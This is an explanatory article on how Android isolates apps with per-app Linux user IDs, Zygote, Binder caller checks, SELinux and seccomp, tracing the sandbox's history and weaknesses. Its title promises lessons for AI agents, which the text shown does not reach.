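# Android's one-user-per-app sandbox: how it works, how well it has held, and what it suggests for AI agents

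## What problem does one user per app solve?

Android is an operating system for phones, tablets and other devices, and it runs on Linux. When someone installs an app, Android gives the app its own Linux user ID, much as an administrator would create an account for a new colleague. Linux already had rules for keeping people out of each other's files, and Android was new in using them to keep apps out of each other's files. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, the official description of the mechanism, traces it to the decades-old Unix-style separation of users.

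### Users, files and the kernel

A process is a running program; two open copies of a text editor are two processes. Each has its own memory, which other processes cannot ordinarily read. The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts processes, divides the processor's time among them and controls the disk, the screen and the radios. An ordinary process cannot reach the disk directly. It has to make a system call, a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or send data over the network. Even a hostile program has to go through the kernel to reach the disk, and the kernel can refuse any request, so it is a natural place for security checks.

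The kernel must identify whose request it is handling. Unix, the 1970s operating system whose design Linux draws on, did this with a number called the user ID (UID). According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, every process has several user IDs. The real user ID identifies the process's owner, and the kernel uses the effective user ID to determine the process's permissions for shared resources. The two are usually the same, so one can simply refer to a process's user ID.

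Suppose Alice, with user ID 1001, and Bob, with user ID 1002, share a computer, and Alice keeps a diary in a file. The system stores the file's owner, 1001, and nine permission bits, which separately control whether the owner, a named group of users and everybody else can read the file, write to it or run it as a program. Alice allows herself to read and write the diary and leaves the other bits off. When Bob tries to open it, his text editor runs with user ID 1002 and makes a system call. The kernel compares 1002 with the owner's 1001, finds no match and checks the bits for everybody else. Those are off, so it returns an error. When Alice's editor makes the same call with user ID 1001, the file opens. The kernel doesn't check which program made the call, so Bob is refused even if he uses the same editor as Alice.

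Alice can change those bits as she likes, which is why security engineers call the scheme discretionary access control. If she makes the diary readable to everybody by mistake, the kernel will let Bob read it. Ordinary file permissions also do not restrict root, the user with ID 0. Some process has to run with root's power to create accounts or replace system files. An attacker who controls a process running as root can therefore read the diary whatever permissions Alice has set.

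### Many programs under one account

Now Alice downloads a free game written by a stranger. Because she starts it, the game runs with her user ID, 1001. If it makes a system call to open her diary, the kernel checks that the game's user ID matches the file owner's and opens the file, as the designers of the permission check intended.

Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026), a guide for companies that use Android devices, says that when Android was being developed, Windows and Unix workstations separated users from one another well but did very little to separate the programs run by a single user, so installing a program more or less gave it that user's privileges. In the guide's example, a person can try a webmail site with little worry because the browser limits what a page can do, but installing a mail program requires trusting its developer and may leave the machine altered even after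 the program is removed. This was tolerable when the danger on a shared computer came mostly from the other people using it. A phone usually has one human user and dozens of programs from companies that the user could not name, so separating human accounts protects very little.

Much of the damage that malicious software does on desktops follows from this and requires no technical break-in. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts someone's files and demands money for the key. Ransomware that only rewrites files the current account could already write breaks none of the operating system's rules.

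Stolen logins work the same way. After someone signs in to a website, the browser keeps a token, usually in a small file called a cookie, and sends it on later visits in place of the password. Anyone who copies the token can often use the account without the password. Google (2024) reported that Chrome on Windows had encrypted its cookies with a Windows facility that protects data from other users of the machine but not from malware running as the logged-in user. Malware known as infostealers had Windows decrypt the cookies. Chrome then added a service with system privileges that records the requesting app's identity in the encrypted data and decrypts it only for that app. Malware then has to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome, and antivirus software is more likely to notice either.

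The post is good evidence because Google was describing a weakness in its own product. It also shows that the contrast between desktops and phones is not absolute, since by Google's comparison Apple's macOS already tied stored secrets to particular apps through its Keychain. Such repairs add the program's identity to systems that had recorded only the person's, one kind of secret at a time. The Chrome change began with cookies, with passwords and payment data to follow, and did not protect ordinary files such as a diary in a folder.

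### Why Android did not simply vet its apps

Google's 2026 guide also describes the alternatives available to Android's designers. They could have built apps from web technology, which already limited what a page could do, but it needed heavy modification and was too demanding for the phones of the time. They could have required a virtual environment such as Java's, which runs an app's code and supervises it. That would have tied developers to one language and ruled out native code, which is compiled directly for the processor and which games in particular needed. Phone carriers' app stores were increasingly using a third approach, in which a gatekeeper inspects every app and the approved ones run with broad access to the device. Google wanted people to be able to install software from anywhere, so it needed a limit that would hold for apps nobody had inspected. Some research systems started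 each process with no rights and granted it specific ones, but few were fit for general use. Linux was fit for general use and had user IDs.

This is a company's account of its own decision, written long after the event. Its passage on gatekeepers flatters the company, which itself runs an app store with a review process, but the technical half of the argument doesn't depend on that passage. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that if developers may write apps in any language, the system cannot rely on checks made at compile time, so it has to confine each app while it runs.

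### Apps as parties in their own right

In computer security, a principal is an actor to which a system assigns rights and whose requests it allows or denies. On Alice's desktop, the principals are Alice and Bob, and the system treats what the game does as something Alice is doing. Mayrhofer and colleagues summarize Android's security model in five rules, and the fifth makes apps principals. An Android app does not have the full authority of the person who installed it. The game and the diary app are separate principals, so Alice's decision to run the game gives it no right to the diary app's data.

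Under the first of the five rules, when parties need to deal with one another, an action should go ahead only if every main party consents to it. These parties are normally the user, the developer and the platform, meaning Android itself. On a phone that an employer manages, the employer's policy also counts as a party. Consent here means any way a party states or enforces its intent, and a developer mostly consents through the code it signs and publishes.

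Mayrhofer and colleagues illustrate the rule with one app sharing data with another. If Alice sends a picture from a photo app to a messaging app, she consents by choosing the messaging app from a list. The photo app's developer has consented by writing code that offers the picture, and the messaging app's developer by writing code that accepts it. The platform transfers the picture and ensures that the messaging app gets nothing else. On a traditional desktop, the messaging program could have read the whole photo folder.

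Control over stored data is divided similarly. An app controls the files in its private directory, the user controls those in shared storage, and the platform controls special system data such as the record of which permissions each app holds. Alice therefore cannot normally open her banking app's private files, even though she owns the phone, which surprises people used to desktops. Mayrhofer and colleagues accept that their model appears to give users less power than older systems did. They argue that nobody can trick Alice into handing over what she has no power to hand over, and that no app can misuse her full authority if no app can act with it.

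The paper itself raises two fair objections. The first is that Android is one of the consenting parties and also enforces everyone's consent. Seen as a single entity, it has far more power than the other parties. Mayrhofer and colleagues prefer to see it as many components that the kernel isolates from each other, but they concede that some components still hold disproportionate power in practice. The second objection is that the rule restricts an owner who wants to inspect what an app is doing on her own phone. The usual way around it is rooting, which the paper defines as modifying the system so that processes can start outside its sandboxing and isolation. A rooted device no longer conforms to Android's compatibility rules.

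The other objection concerns the user's consent, which Mayrhofer and colleagues call by far the hardest to make meaningful. People who see too many prompts stop reading them, so Android's designers prefer, where they can, to treat the user's choice as the permission. For example, someone who picks a single contact from a list shares that contact without being asked for access to the whole address book.

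All four authors worked at Google, and the paper was the first formal publication of a model that, by their account, had guided Android from its earliest versions. They say the rules grew out of practical experience, and they formalize the model only in part. The paper is best read as the engineers' statement of what the system is for, and that statement has lasted. Bayton's *What's new in the 2026 Android Security Paper?* (2026), which compares Google's latest guide with notes on earlier editions, found that the core architecture, including the Linux sandbox, had stayed largely the same over the last few years.

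### What Android expects a hostile app to try

A threat model lists the attacks that a system's designers commit to resisting. The one that Mayrhofer and colleagues published covers thieves who have the phone, hostile networks and malicious files, but the part that matters most for the sandbox concerns untrusted code. It assumes that users may install apps from any source, even if no central body has checked them. The paper lists seven threats.

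| Label | Threat | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| T.A1 | Abusing interfaces that the operating system offers | Spyware that collects data through ordinary system functions |
| T.A2 | Abusing interfaces that other apps offer | A game that gets another app to fetch data for it |
| T.A3 | Running code from the web without explicit consent | A script on a web page |
| T.A4 | Imitating the screens of the system or another app | A false login page that collects a PIN |
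| T.A5 | Reading what the system or another app displays | Copying a bank balance off the screen |
| T.A6 | Injecting input into the system or another app | False taps on a "confirm" button |
| T.A7 | Exploiting bugs in the operating system | An attack on the kernel, a driver or a system service |

The table lists attackers roughly from those with the fewest means to those with the most. Only the last entry by definition exploits a flaw in the operating system. A spying app may use only functions that Android provides to every developer, with permissions the user granted. A fake login page is just an image on the screen, and it succeeds if the user types in the PIN. File permissions stop neither attack, so even perfect isolation between user IDs would leave most of the attacks in the table possible.

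### Escapes, and harm inside the rules

A sandbox is a set of limits that holds even if the program inside it is hostile. A vulnerability is a mistake in a system that lets someone do what its rules forbid, and an exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of it. Privilege escalation means gaining rights the system did not grant, as when a process that started with an app's user ID ends up running as root. A sandbox escape is a privilege escalation that gets a process past the sandbox's limits. According to the Android Open Source Project, an attacker must generally compromise the Linux kernel to break out on a properly configured device. An attacker may instead go through the drivers and system services named in T.A7, some of which hold rights that no ordinary app has.

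Google's 2026 guide describes a common fraud in which a caller persuades the victim to install an app and grant it access to Android's accessibility services, which let software read the screen and operate the phone for people with disabilities. The app can then take over the phone without breaking the kernel's isolation. It still has its own user ID, and it uses access the victim granted. Google responded in Android 16 by blocking users from granting this access to a newly downloaded app during a call with a number outside their contacts.

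A kernel bug, by contrast, can be patched. Once the patch reaches a phone, attackers can no longer use that bug there, and legitimate apps lose nothing. The accessibility fraud can't be patched this way, because blind users depend on the same powers that the fraudster wants. Mayrhofer and colleagues make the general point when they discuss defense in depth, the practice of layering protections so that one failure does not undo the rest. They argue that a robust system is not enough if an attacker can reach every goal through behavior that the system accepts.

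T.A2 falls between the two. If a game gets a badly written contacts app to send it Alice's address book, the vulnerability is in the contacts app. The game has stayed inside its own sandbox, but it has received data that Android's rules would have denied it if it had requested it directly.

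## How does Android turn a Linux user ID into a sandbox?

Suppose Alice installs a weather app on a tablet she shares with Bob. Before the app can show her a local forecast, the installer has to assign it a user ID, another process has to start the app under that ID, and the location service has to check whether the app with that ID has permission to access the tablet's location.

### The signature

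The app arrives as a single package file containing its code, its images and a manifest, where the developer lists the permissions the app may request. The developer signs the package with a secret private key and includes the matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. The installer makes this check before it accepts the app, and the check fails if anyone has changed the package since it was signed.

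A valid signature shows that the holder of some key signed exactly this package, but not that the holder is the weather company. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that Android implicitly trusts whichever key signed the first copy, and that its security model doesn't cover someone swapping the package in transit before Alice first installs it. Once the app is installed, every update has to come from the same signer, so nobody else, including the app store, can replace the weather app's code and inherit its stored data.

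In early versions of Android, a developer had to keep using an app's original signing key, even after someone had stolen a copy. Android 9 introduced a signature format that lets the developer use the old key to authorize a new one. The app package includes proof of this authorization, so a device that trusted the old key can accept updates signed with the new one.

Once the app's signature passes verification, the installer assigns the app a user ID, such as 10123, and Android records which package name it belongs to. The app keeps this ID through updates, but it may well have a different one on another device. The package name and signing key identify the app across devices.

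### The numbers

The Android Open Source Project (2007) keeps the list of reserved user IDs in one source file, under the warning "DO NOT EVER RENUMBER". This is presumably because the disk stores each file's owner as a number, so a renumbered service would lose access to its own files or gain access to another service's. The main entries are listed below.

| User ID | Owner |
|---|---|
| 0 | Root |
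| 1000 | The system server, a process that runs many of Android's core services |
| 1001 | Telephony |
| 1002 | Bluetooth |
| 2000 | The command line that developers use for debugging |
| 10000–19999 | Installed apps |
| 90000–99999 | Isolated processes |

In the earlier desktop example, user IDs 1001 and 1002 belonged to Alice and Bob. On Android, those IDs belong to the telephone and Bluetooth software, and no entry in the list represents a person.

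People come in through an offset. Since Android 4, several people have been able to use one device with separate apps and data, but the Linux kernel has only a single range of user IDs and no way to express "Bob's copy of the weather app". Android therefore numbers the people too and combines the two numbers:

user ID = device user × 100000 + app ID

Alice set up the tablet and is device user 0, so her copy of the app runs as 10123. If Bob is device user 10, his copy runs as 10 × 100000 + 10123 = 1010123. Code from the Android Open Source Project (2012) also does the calculation in reverse. Dividing 1010123 by 100000 gives 10, which is Bob, and the remainder is 10123, the app. The kernel doesn't use this arithmetic and isolates the two copies because their user IDs differ, as it would any two accounts.

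A process list shows an app's user ID as a name. A conventional Linux system looks up that name in a file of accounts. Android has no such entry for each app, so its C library, the basic code that most programs rely on, works out the name from the user ID. The name consists of "u" and the device user's number, then "_a" and the app ID minus 10000 (Android Open Source Project, 2008). Alice's weather app appears as u0_a123 and Bob's as u10_a123.

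Mozilla's *Isolated Processes and App Zygote Preloading on Android*, a guide for Firefox developers, includes a real line from a process list. The line describes a Firefox tab running as process 19936, which was started by process 5586. Its owner is u0_a331, which means app ID 10331 for the first device user.

### Starting the app

On Linux a new process begins as a copy of an existing one, an operation called a fork, and the copy inherits the original's user ID. All of Alice's desktop programs ran as 1001 because each descended from a program that already had that ID. Android needs its app processes to have thousands of different IDs, so the process it copies must start out as root to be able to change its user ID to any of them.

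This parent is called Zygote. According to the Android Open Source Project's *About the Zygote processes*, init, the first program to run, starts Zygote when the device boots. When Alice taps the weather app's icon, the system server sends Zygote a command over a local connection. Zygote forks and sends back the new process's number. Some devices fork a few processes in advance to save time.

Copying a running process also saves time and memory, as Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design* explains. Most apps need the Java runtime, the program that executes Java code, and starting it afresh for each app would be slow. Zygote already has it loaded, and the copies share any memory that none of them changes. The document also notes that starting a process on Android takes several messages between system components, while desktop Linux needs only a system call or two. Android doesn't tell the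 new process which app package to load until near the end of that exchange, so the developer's code isn't yet running while the process still has root's powers.

Between the fork and that point the process gives up those powers. One version of the code, which the Android Open Source Project publishes, takes these steps in order:

1. It narrows the process's view of storage. An empty temporary file system covers the folders where apps keep their private data, and the process then puts back only the folders that this app may see.
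2. It sets the groups to which the process belongs.
3. It installs a filter on the system calls that the process can make, one of the later additions to the sandbox.
4. It changes the process's user ID to the app's.
5. It gives the process its label under SELinux, a second set of rules that Android added on top of user IDs.

The user ID has to change late because the earlier steps need root's powers. The change covers the real ID, the effective ID and the saved ID, which Linux would otherwise let the process switch back to. The code also checks that the change succeeded, because a process that continued after a failed change would still be root. In early Android versions, some processes did continue, and attackers exploited this.

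This order has a small drawback, noted in a code comment. Android installs the filter while the process is still privileged, so the filter has to allow the privileged calls that the remaining steps make. The weather app therefore runs with a filter that permits a few calls needed only during its startup. Most of those calls would now fail anyway, because the app no longer has the rights they require.

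### Private files

The installer also creates a private data directory for the app, owned by user ID 10123. If a game with user ID 10087 tries to open the weather app's list of saved places, the kernel compares the game's user ID with the owner's, as it did when Bob tried to open Alice's diary, and returns an error. In the version of Zygote's code described above, the kernel often doesn't reach that check because the folder is missing from the game's view of the disk.

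The directory's default permissions used to be 751. Linux writes permissions as three digits, for the owner, the group and everybody else. The final 1 let other apps pass through the directory but not list its contents, so an app that knew a file's exact name could open it if the developer had left it readable. The Android Open Source Project changed the default to 700, which admits only the owner, for apps built for Android 7 or later. An app could still loosen its own directory's permissions, which is one reason Android later added rules that apps can't change.

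Many memory cards use a file system from the FAT family, which doesn't record who owns a file, so the kernel has no owner to compare with an app's user ID. According to Mayrhofer and colleagues, Android works around this by using the package name included in each app's folder on the card. The system already knows which user ID goes with that name, so it presents every file in the folder as if that ID owned it. From Android 10, an app sees only its own folder on such storage and the photos, videos and other media that it created.

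These checks don't depend on the language an app is written in. If the weather app includes native code, that code can overwrite any of the app's own memory, including the Java runtime that might otherwise have supervised it. But it must still make a system call to open a file, and the kernel treats that call as a request from user ID 10123. The same checks apply to Android's preinstalled apps and to the libraries that apps load.

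### Asking for the location

File permissions can't control every request. The location service, for example, collects readings of the tablet's position in its own process, which has rights that the weather app lacks. To get those readings, the app has to send the service a message, and the service decides whether to answer.

Android carries such messages through Binder. The app calls what looks like an ordinary function, and code in its process packs the arguments into a transaction, a single message to another process. The transaction passes through a driver in the kernel. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Binder overview*, a thread in the receiving process then unpacks the arguments, runs the function and sends the result back the same way. A camera app reaches the camera this way, by calling a camera server that in turn calls the software for the hardware.

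Because every transaction passes through the kernel, the receiver can learn who sent it without trusting the sender. The kernel records the weather app's process as having user ID 10123, and the Binder driver attaches that number to the transaction. Aospbooks, an unofficial online book on Android's source code, points out that the sender can't forge the number. A service reads it by calling getCallingUid, a function documented on Android Developers' *Binder* reference page.

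The location service then passes the user ID to Android's permission service. According to Mayrhofer and colleagues, Android keeps a central record of each app's permissions, and the permission service reports whether user ID 10123 has the location permission. If it does, the forecast appears. If Alice has refused, the permission service denies the request, and nothing the app does within its own process can change the record.

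How the permission gets into the record depends on its class. Android grants low-risk permissions automatically at installation, mainly so that others can see what an app can do. Location is a runtime permission, so the developer must list it in the manifest and, since Android 6.0, the app must also ask Alice for it while running. Before that, users accepted every permission at once when they installed an app, and Google concluded that they weren't equipped to decide at that moment. Since Android 10, Alice can limit location access to when she is using the app, and since Android 11 she can allow it just once. For some riskier powers, such as reading every notification, the app can't show a prompt, so she has to turn them on in the settings. Alice can't grant permissions in two other classes. Manufacturers grant one class to apps they preinstall, and Android grants the other only to software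 signed with the same key as the component that declared the permission.

A service often needs to make calls of its own to handle a request. If other code in the same process checks permissions during those calls, it will use the weather app's user ID and may refuse something the service is entitled to do. Android therefore lets the service temporarily replace the caller's identity with its own, then restore the caller's. The service has to check the caller's permissions before making this switch, because otherwise it will check its own, which are far broader.

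The reference page also documents that getCallingUid returns the service's own user ID if the thread that calls it isn't handling an incoming call. A service that hands the request to another thread and checks there may therefore approve any request. A stricter variant of the function reports an error instead. The page also warns that a caller can set the work source, a value meant to identify on whose behalf a call is made, to anything, so a service should use it only if it already trusts the caller. The kernel guarantees the user ID attached to each transaction, but each service's developers are responsible for checking it correctly.

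### Why services don't check the process instead

Every process also has a process ID, such as the 19936 in Firefox's line, and the Binder driver supplies that too. A service could in principle use it to look up the sender. According to Mayrhofer and colleagues, one advantage of giving each app its own user ID is that services can avoid such checks, which are prone to race conditions (errors that depend on which of two events happens first).

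To exploit the race, a hostile app with process ID 19936 sends a request and immediately exits. The kernel reuses process IDs, so it may give 19936 to a new process in a privileged part of the system. When the service looks up 19936, it finds the privileged process and grants the request. Fuchsia's *AIBinder_getCallingPid*, which documents the Binder function for reading the caller's process ID, warns programmers about this sequence. Security engineers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the facts change between when a program checks them and when it relies on them.

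A user ID doesn't have this problem, because 10123 belongs to the weather app even when none of its processes is running. The service doesn't need to find the sender again. An app's processes also share one user ID, so a permission that Alice grants once covers the whole app.

A caller can also hide its process ID from a service. A sender waits for a reply to an ordinary Binder call but not to a one-way message, which arrives with a process ID of 0. The reference page warns that a misbehaving app can send a one-way message even when the service expects an ordinary call. For years Android's documentation nevertheless suggested that services could use the process ID to check permissions. A later change, which e Foundation carries in its own variant of Android, tells programmers to use it mostly for debugging, not as a security identifier. According to the note with the change, this had "needed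 to be documented for a long time".

### Permissions that the kernel checks

The weather app also has to download the forecast, and it reaches the network directly rather than through a service. A program opens a network connection by requesting a socket from the kernel, which is an endpoint for sending and receiving data. The kernel doesn't recognize Android's permissions, but it does support groups, which let several people share files on an ordinary Linux machine.

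Android uses Linux groups to grant internet access. The Android Open Source Project's list of reserved IDs includes a 3000 series used only for groups, which it describes as special capabilities that the kernel is aware of. Members of group 3003 can create internet sockets. Group 3002 allows certain Bluetooth connections, and group 3005 allows a process to configure network interfaces. If a weather app's manifest requests internet access, Zygote adds 3003 when it sets the new process's groups, before the process gives up root. An app without the permission starts outside the group and can't add itself, because its process loses the right to change its groups before the app's code runs.

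Android enforces its permissions in two places. When a service holds the resource, as with location, the service checks the caller's user ID on each request. When an app could access the resource directly through the kernel, the kernel has to make the check. Service checks are far more flexible because they can apply rules such as "only while the app is in use". Kernel checks leave less room for error because they don't depend on service code to include the check.

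### Apps that share a user ID

For most of Android's history, two apps could request a shared user ID in their manifests. The Android 9 compatibility rules in the Android Open Source Project's *UID and Process Isolation* required every device to give each app a unique ID and a separate process, but also to let several properly signed apps run under the same ID.

Android let apps share a user ID only if they were signed with the same key, which limited sharing to apps from the same developer. Without this rule, a hostile game could have joined a bank app's ID. But a company with a calendar app and a mail app could let both read the same files with no further work.

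Apps that shared a user ID also shared everything that depended on it. The kernel couldn't protect one app's files from the other, and a service that looked up permissions by user ID would find the same permissions for both. If a mail app had access to contacts, a calendar app with the same ID had it too, and an attacker who took over the calendar through a bug also got the mail. The developer had agreed to this, but the user could hardly know about it.

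Google deprecated shared user IDs in Android 10 because, according to its developer documentation, they cause unpredictable behavior in the package manager, the component that installs and keeps track of apps. An app that already uses a shared ID can't easily stop, since its files on users' devices belong to that ID. Developers who want two of their apps to cooperate can keep separate IDs and use a content provider, a component that gives other apps chosen pieces of an app's data on request. They can protect it with a permission that Android grants only to apps signed with the same key. The two apps then share only the data the developer chose, so a bug in the calendar no longer exposes the whole mailbox.

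### Isolated processes

A single user ID can also be too coarse for an app that needs to isolate some of its own code. A browser runs code from every website that Alice visits. If all of it ran under the browser's user ID, a page that exploited a bug in the code for displaying pages could read her saved passwords and history, because the kernel would treat this as the browser reading its own files.

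Since Android 4.1, an app has been able to mark part of itself as an isolated process. Android runs that part under a temporary user ID between 90000 and 99999, which owns no files and holds no permissions. In Mozilla's example from a test browser, the process's owner is u0_i9795. The "i" marks an isolated process, and adding 90000 to 9795 gives the user ID, 99795. If a web page needs something that requires a permission, the isolated process has to request it from the main part of the app, which can deny the request.

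Besides the temporary ID, SELinux rules keep an isolated process away from the network, hardware devices and nearly all system services, according to Chromium. The copy of these rules that Unplugged publishes with its version of Android lets isolated processes look up two services, one that manages running apps and one that handles the display. They can also read and write the app's files, but only those another process has already opened and passed to them. The browser can therefore pass one downloaded picture to an isolated process for display without giving it access to the picture's folder.

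Chrome draws web pages in isolated processes, but its process for the graphics chip runs under the browser's own user ID and has the same privileges as the browser. On a desktop, Chrome's developers can write intermediate sandboxes for helpers like this one. On Android the operating system controls the policy, so an app's process gets either all of the app's rights or the very few that an isolated process has. Chrome can restrict an isolated process further with its own filter on system calls, because such filters can only add restrictions.

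Firefox's documentation describes isolated tabs as a feature to turn on for testing in a hidden settings menu. Android limits the overhead of the extra processes by letting an app have its own Zygote, an option since Android 10. This Zygote has the app's libraries already loaded, and Android forks the isolated processes from it. In Mozilla's example, the app's Zygote runs as u0_a212 with process ID 6475, and the tab it started runs as u0_i0 with 6475 as its parent.

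## Why were user IDs not enough, and what did Android add?

Mayrhofer and colleagues, who are Android engineers, list the faults of the original sandbox, starting with the system's own programs. Android needs some processes to run as root, for example to mount a memory card. Almost nothing confined these processes, so an attacker who exploited a mistake in one gained control of the device. Processes with the system's user ID, 1000, could also do a great deal of damage, because Android exempted them from its permission checks.

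The safety of an app's data also depended on how careful its developer was. In 2011 Skype's Android app kept the user's date of birth, home address, contacts and chat logs in unencrypted files that every other app could read and change. Smalley and Craig describe this case and two like it in *Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (2013). In one of the other two, any app could disable Lookout, a security app, by rewriting its settings.

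Files also leaked in less obvious ways. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the file's permission bits and gives the process a handle, a number it uses for all later reads and writes. The kernel doesn't check the bits again, so if the process starts another program without closing the handle, or sends the handle to the wrong process through Binder, the receiver can read the file whatever its user ID. A hostile app can also replace an ordinary file that a privileged process expects with a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another path. If the process follows the link, it may change a system file on the app's behalf.

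Memory cards, whose file systems record no owners, were the last item on the list.

### SELinux and the end of all-powerful root

SELinux had long been part of the standard Linux kernel, but Android didn't use it. Under SELinux, every process and file carries a label, and a policy lists what processes with one label may do to objects with another. The kernel refuses anything the policy doesn't list. The policy comes with the operating system, so an app can't loosen it for its own files, which is why the scheme is called mandatory access control. A system call must pass the ordinary permission check and then the policy check, as a diagram in Vander Stoep (2015), *ioctl command whitelisting in SELinux*, shows.

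Linux also divides root's powers into separate capabilities, such as changing a file's owner or overriding file permissions, and SELinux checks each use of them. A process can therefore run as user ID 0 with almost none of root's usual powers.

Smalley and Craig, who worked at the US National Security Agency, built a version of Android with SELinux and ran known attacks against it. One of these, GingerBreak, targeted vold, a root process that mounts memory cards. Vold acted on messages without checking that they came from the kernel, and it checked a number in each message against an upper limit but not a lower one. Malware had already used GingerBreak on real phones.

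The policy stopped GingerBreak almost at once by blocking the attacking program from looking up information about vold. The two researchers then allowed that step to see what would happen next, and did the same each time the policy blocked a later one. The policy also blocked the program from opening the kind of connection over which vold received its messages, which put the bug out of reach. It blocked vold from running a program from outside the system's own files, and it blocked the attempt to leave behind a file that would give root access later. After the researchers had allowed all of these steps, the attacker had a command line with user ID 0, but its SELinux label still denied it root's powers.

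Another attack, Zimperlich, worked because Zygote originally didn't check whether the change of user ID had succeeded. The attacking app ended up running as root. But setting the SELinux label didn't depend on that change, so the app still got its usual label and couldn't modify the system.

These tests have limits. Smalley and Craig were judging their own work, although they had written the policy before they read about any of the attacks. One attack got past the policy in its first step by tampering with memory that processes share, and only the label on the resulting command line contained it. The attackers hadn't had to plan for SELinux. None of the attacks gained control of the kernel, which enforces the policy.

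When the weather app requests Alice's location, the kernel passes a message from the app to the system server. SELinux can decide whether those two processes may communicate, but no kernel policy can distinguish a request for the location from a request for the time. Android's permissions still have to do that. Mayrhofer and colleagues match each mechanism to one of the three parties whose consent Android requires: developers use file permissions, users grant Android permissions, and the platform sets the SELinux policy.

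Smalley and Craig wrote the policy from scratch because the standard one suited ordinary Linux systems and was too large for a phone. Theirs had 1,251 rules granting access, compared with 96,010 in Fedora, a desktop version of Linux. App developers didn't have to write any rules.

The first public release came on January 6, 2012, and Google's invitation to contribute the code to Android followed three days later (Smalley, 2014). Android 4.3 included SELinux in July 2013 in permissive mode, which records violations without blocking them. That October, Android 4.4 enforced the policy on four processes that ran as root, including vold and Zygote. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android 5 extended enforcement to everything, with more than 60 separate labels for processes.

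Phones took longer to catch up. According to Google engineer Vander Stoep's talk *Android: protecting the kernel* (2016), 2016 was the first year in which more than half of Android devices enforced SELinux throughout.

Android also had to split up system programs, because a policy that confines a process still has to allow everything the process legitimately does. Android 7 split the media server, which handles audio and video files from untrusted sources, into several processes with fewer rights each. Android 8 moved the code that talks to hardware into separate processes. Android 10 moved the software that decodes media into a tightly restricted sandbox. According to Mayrhofer and colleagues, about 80 percent of the serious vulnerabilities in Android's media components had come from that software.

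### From one label for all apps to one each

In Android 5, every third-party app had the same SELinux label. The policy separated apps from the system, but only user IDs separated the game from the diary app, so a developer who repeated Skype's mistake would have exposed the same kind of data.

The National Security Agency's version had already dealt with this by adding a category to the label of each app and its files. The policy let an app open only files with a matching category, so the kernel would have stopped other apps from reading Skype's files even though the files' permission bits allowed it.

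Android adopted categories in two stages. Android 6 used them to separate the device's users, so Bob's apps had different categories from Alice's. It also introduced the private home directories described earlier, although developers could still open them up. Android 9 gave each app its own category, so developers could no longer do that.

Smalley and Craig had acknowledged that per-app categories posed a problem for apps that share files directly on purpose. They replied that Android already preferred sharing through Binder, and that apps with a shared user ID could have the same category. The problem may be part of why Google waited, and it probably explains why the rule covers only apps built for Android 9 or later. Developers of those apps have to share files through a content provider, which can limit access to the intended recipient. Permission bits could only open a file to every app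 on the device, and the Android Open Source Project describes files shared that way as a favorite target for malware.

Google has applied several restrictions like this only to apps built for the Android version that introduced them, or a later one. Apps built for older versions keep working on new phones, but they also keep their weaknesses. Google Play reduces the problem by requiring new apps and updates to target a recent version. That doesn't help with abandoned apps or apps from other sources.

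### Fewer ways into the kernel

The kernel enforces both file permissions and SELinux rules, and all its code shares one region of memory. A mistake in the driver for a wifi chip can therefore let an attacker alter unrelated data, including the record of which user ID a process has. As other parts of Android became harder to attack, the kernel became a better target. OSNews' *Hardening the kernel in Android Oreo* reports that the kernel accounted for more than a third of Android's security bugs in the year before Android 8.

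Vander Stoep attributed the rise partly to SELinux, which made user ID 0 less valuable. He also noted that Google paid researchers more for kernel bugs, so some of the increase may reflect more people looking for them.

One response was to let apps reach less of the kernel. The largest opening was ioctl, a system call that programs use to send device drivers commands other than ordinary reads and writes. Each driver defines its own numbered commands, so one command might return the driver's version and another might read physical memory. According to the abstract for *Ioctl Command Whitelisting in SELinux* (Vander Stoep, 2015), this was hard to police because SELinux could allow or refuse ioctl only for an open file as a whole, and one open file could give access to hundreds of commands.

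He and his colleagues extended SELinux so that a policy could list individual ioctl commands. The check had to be fast, because an Android device makes about 150,000 ioctl calls while starting up. The check uses two 8-bit parts of the command number, its type and its serial number. A driver's commands usually share a type, so the kernel can store the permissions for 256 commands together and look them up quickly.

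The lists were short. According to Vander Stoep's talk, Android kept 29 of the hundreds of network commands that apps had been able to send. It also kept eight of the wifi commands that apps could send through a kind of socket meant only for communication between programs on the same device. For every wifi bug that apps could reach, the driver's programmers had left out a needed check for administrator rights. A list in the policy doesn't depend on each programmer remembering the check, and other people can read it.

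Mayrhofer and colleagues give the shares of app-reachable kernel vulnerabilities behind these changes:

| Way into the kernel | Share of app-reachable kernel vulnerabilities | Android's change |
|---|---|---|
| ioctl, commands to device drivers | 59% | Lists of allowed commands, from Android 6 |
| perf_event_open, a call for measuring performance | 11% | Off by default from Android 7 |
| debugfs, files that help developers debug the kernel | 9% | No access for apps, from Android 6 |

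The talk dates the end of debugfs access to Android 7 instead.

These percentages describe what apps could reach before the restrictions, so they can't be used to estimate where an app would find a kernel bug today. Vander Stoep's sample covered kernel bugs from January 2014 to April 2016. It included low-severity bugs because Google had changed its severity ratings during that time, and it took the more serious ones from the public bulletins for Nexus phones, Google's own devices. An earlier count, which Vander Stoep presented in 2015, had rather different results. Of about 500 kernel crashes, roughly 45 percent happened during a system call and 15 percent during an ioctl call. But crashes show where the kernel fails in ordinary use, and many would not help an attacker.

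The talk also gave results for one phone, the Nexus 6, where the restrictions worked best on functions that apps had never needed. They blocked every known app-reachable bug in the wifi driver, debugfs and the performance tool, but only half of those in the driver for the graphics chip. Apps need the graphics chip to draw on the screen. Android cut the number of commands they could send it from 36 to 16, but apps could still reach bugs behind the remaining 16.

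The seccomp filter applies the same idea with a list of the system calls that a process may make. *Protecting Android with more Linux kernel defenses* (Vander Stoep, 2016) reports that Nexus devices supported such filters from Android 5. Android 7 required support on every device but used the filters mainly for processes that handle media files. Android 8 installed the filter in Zygote, and every app inherits it because apps are forked from Zygote. The system crashes an app that makes a forbidden call.

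Lawrence (2017), a Google engineer who announced the change, writes that the team's list allowed calls used by Android's C library, needed to start the device, or made by popular apps during Google's compatibility tests. That left 17 of 271 calls to block on 64-bit ARM processors, the usual kind in phones, and 70 of 364 on 32-bit ones.

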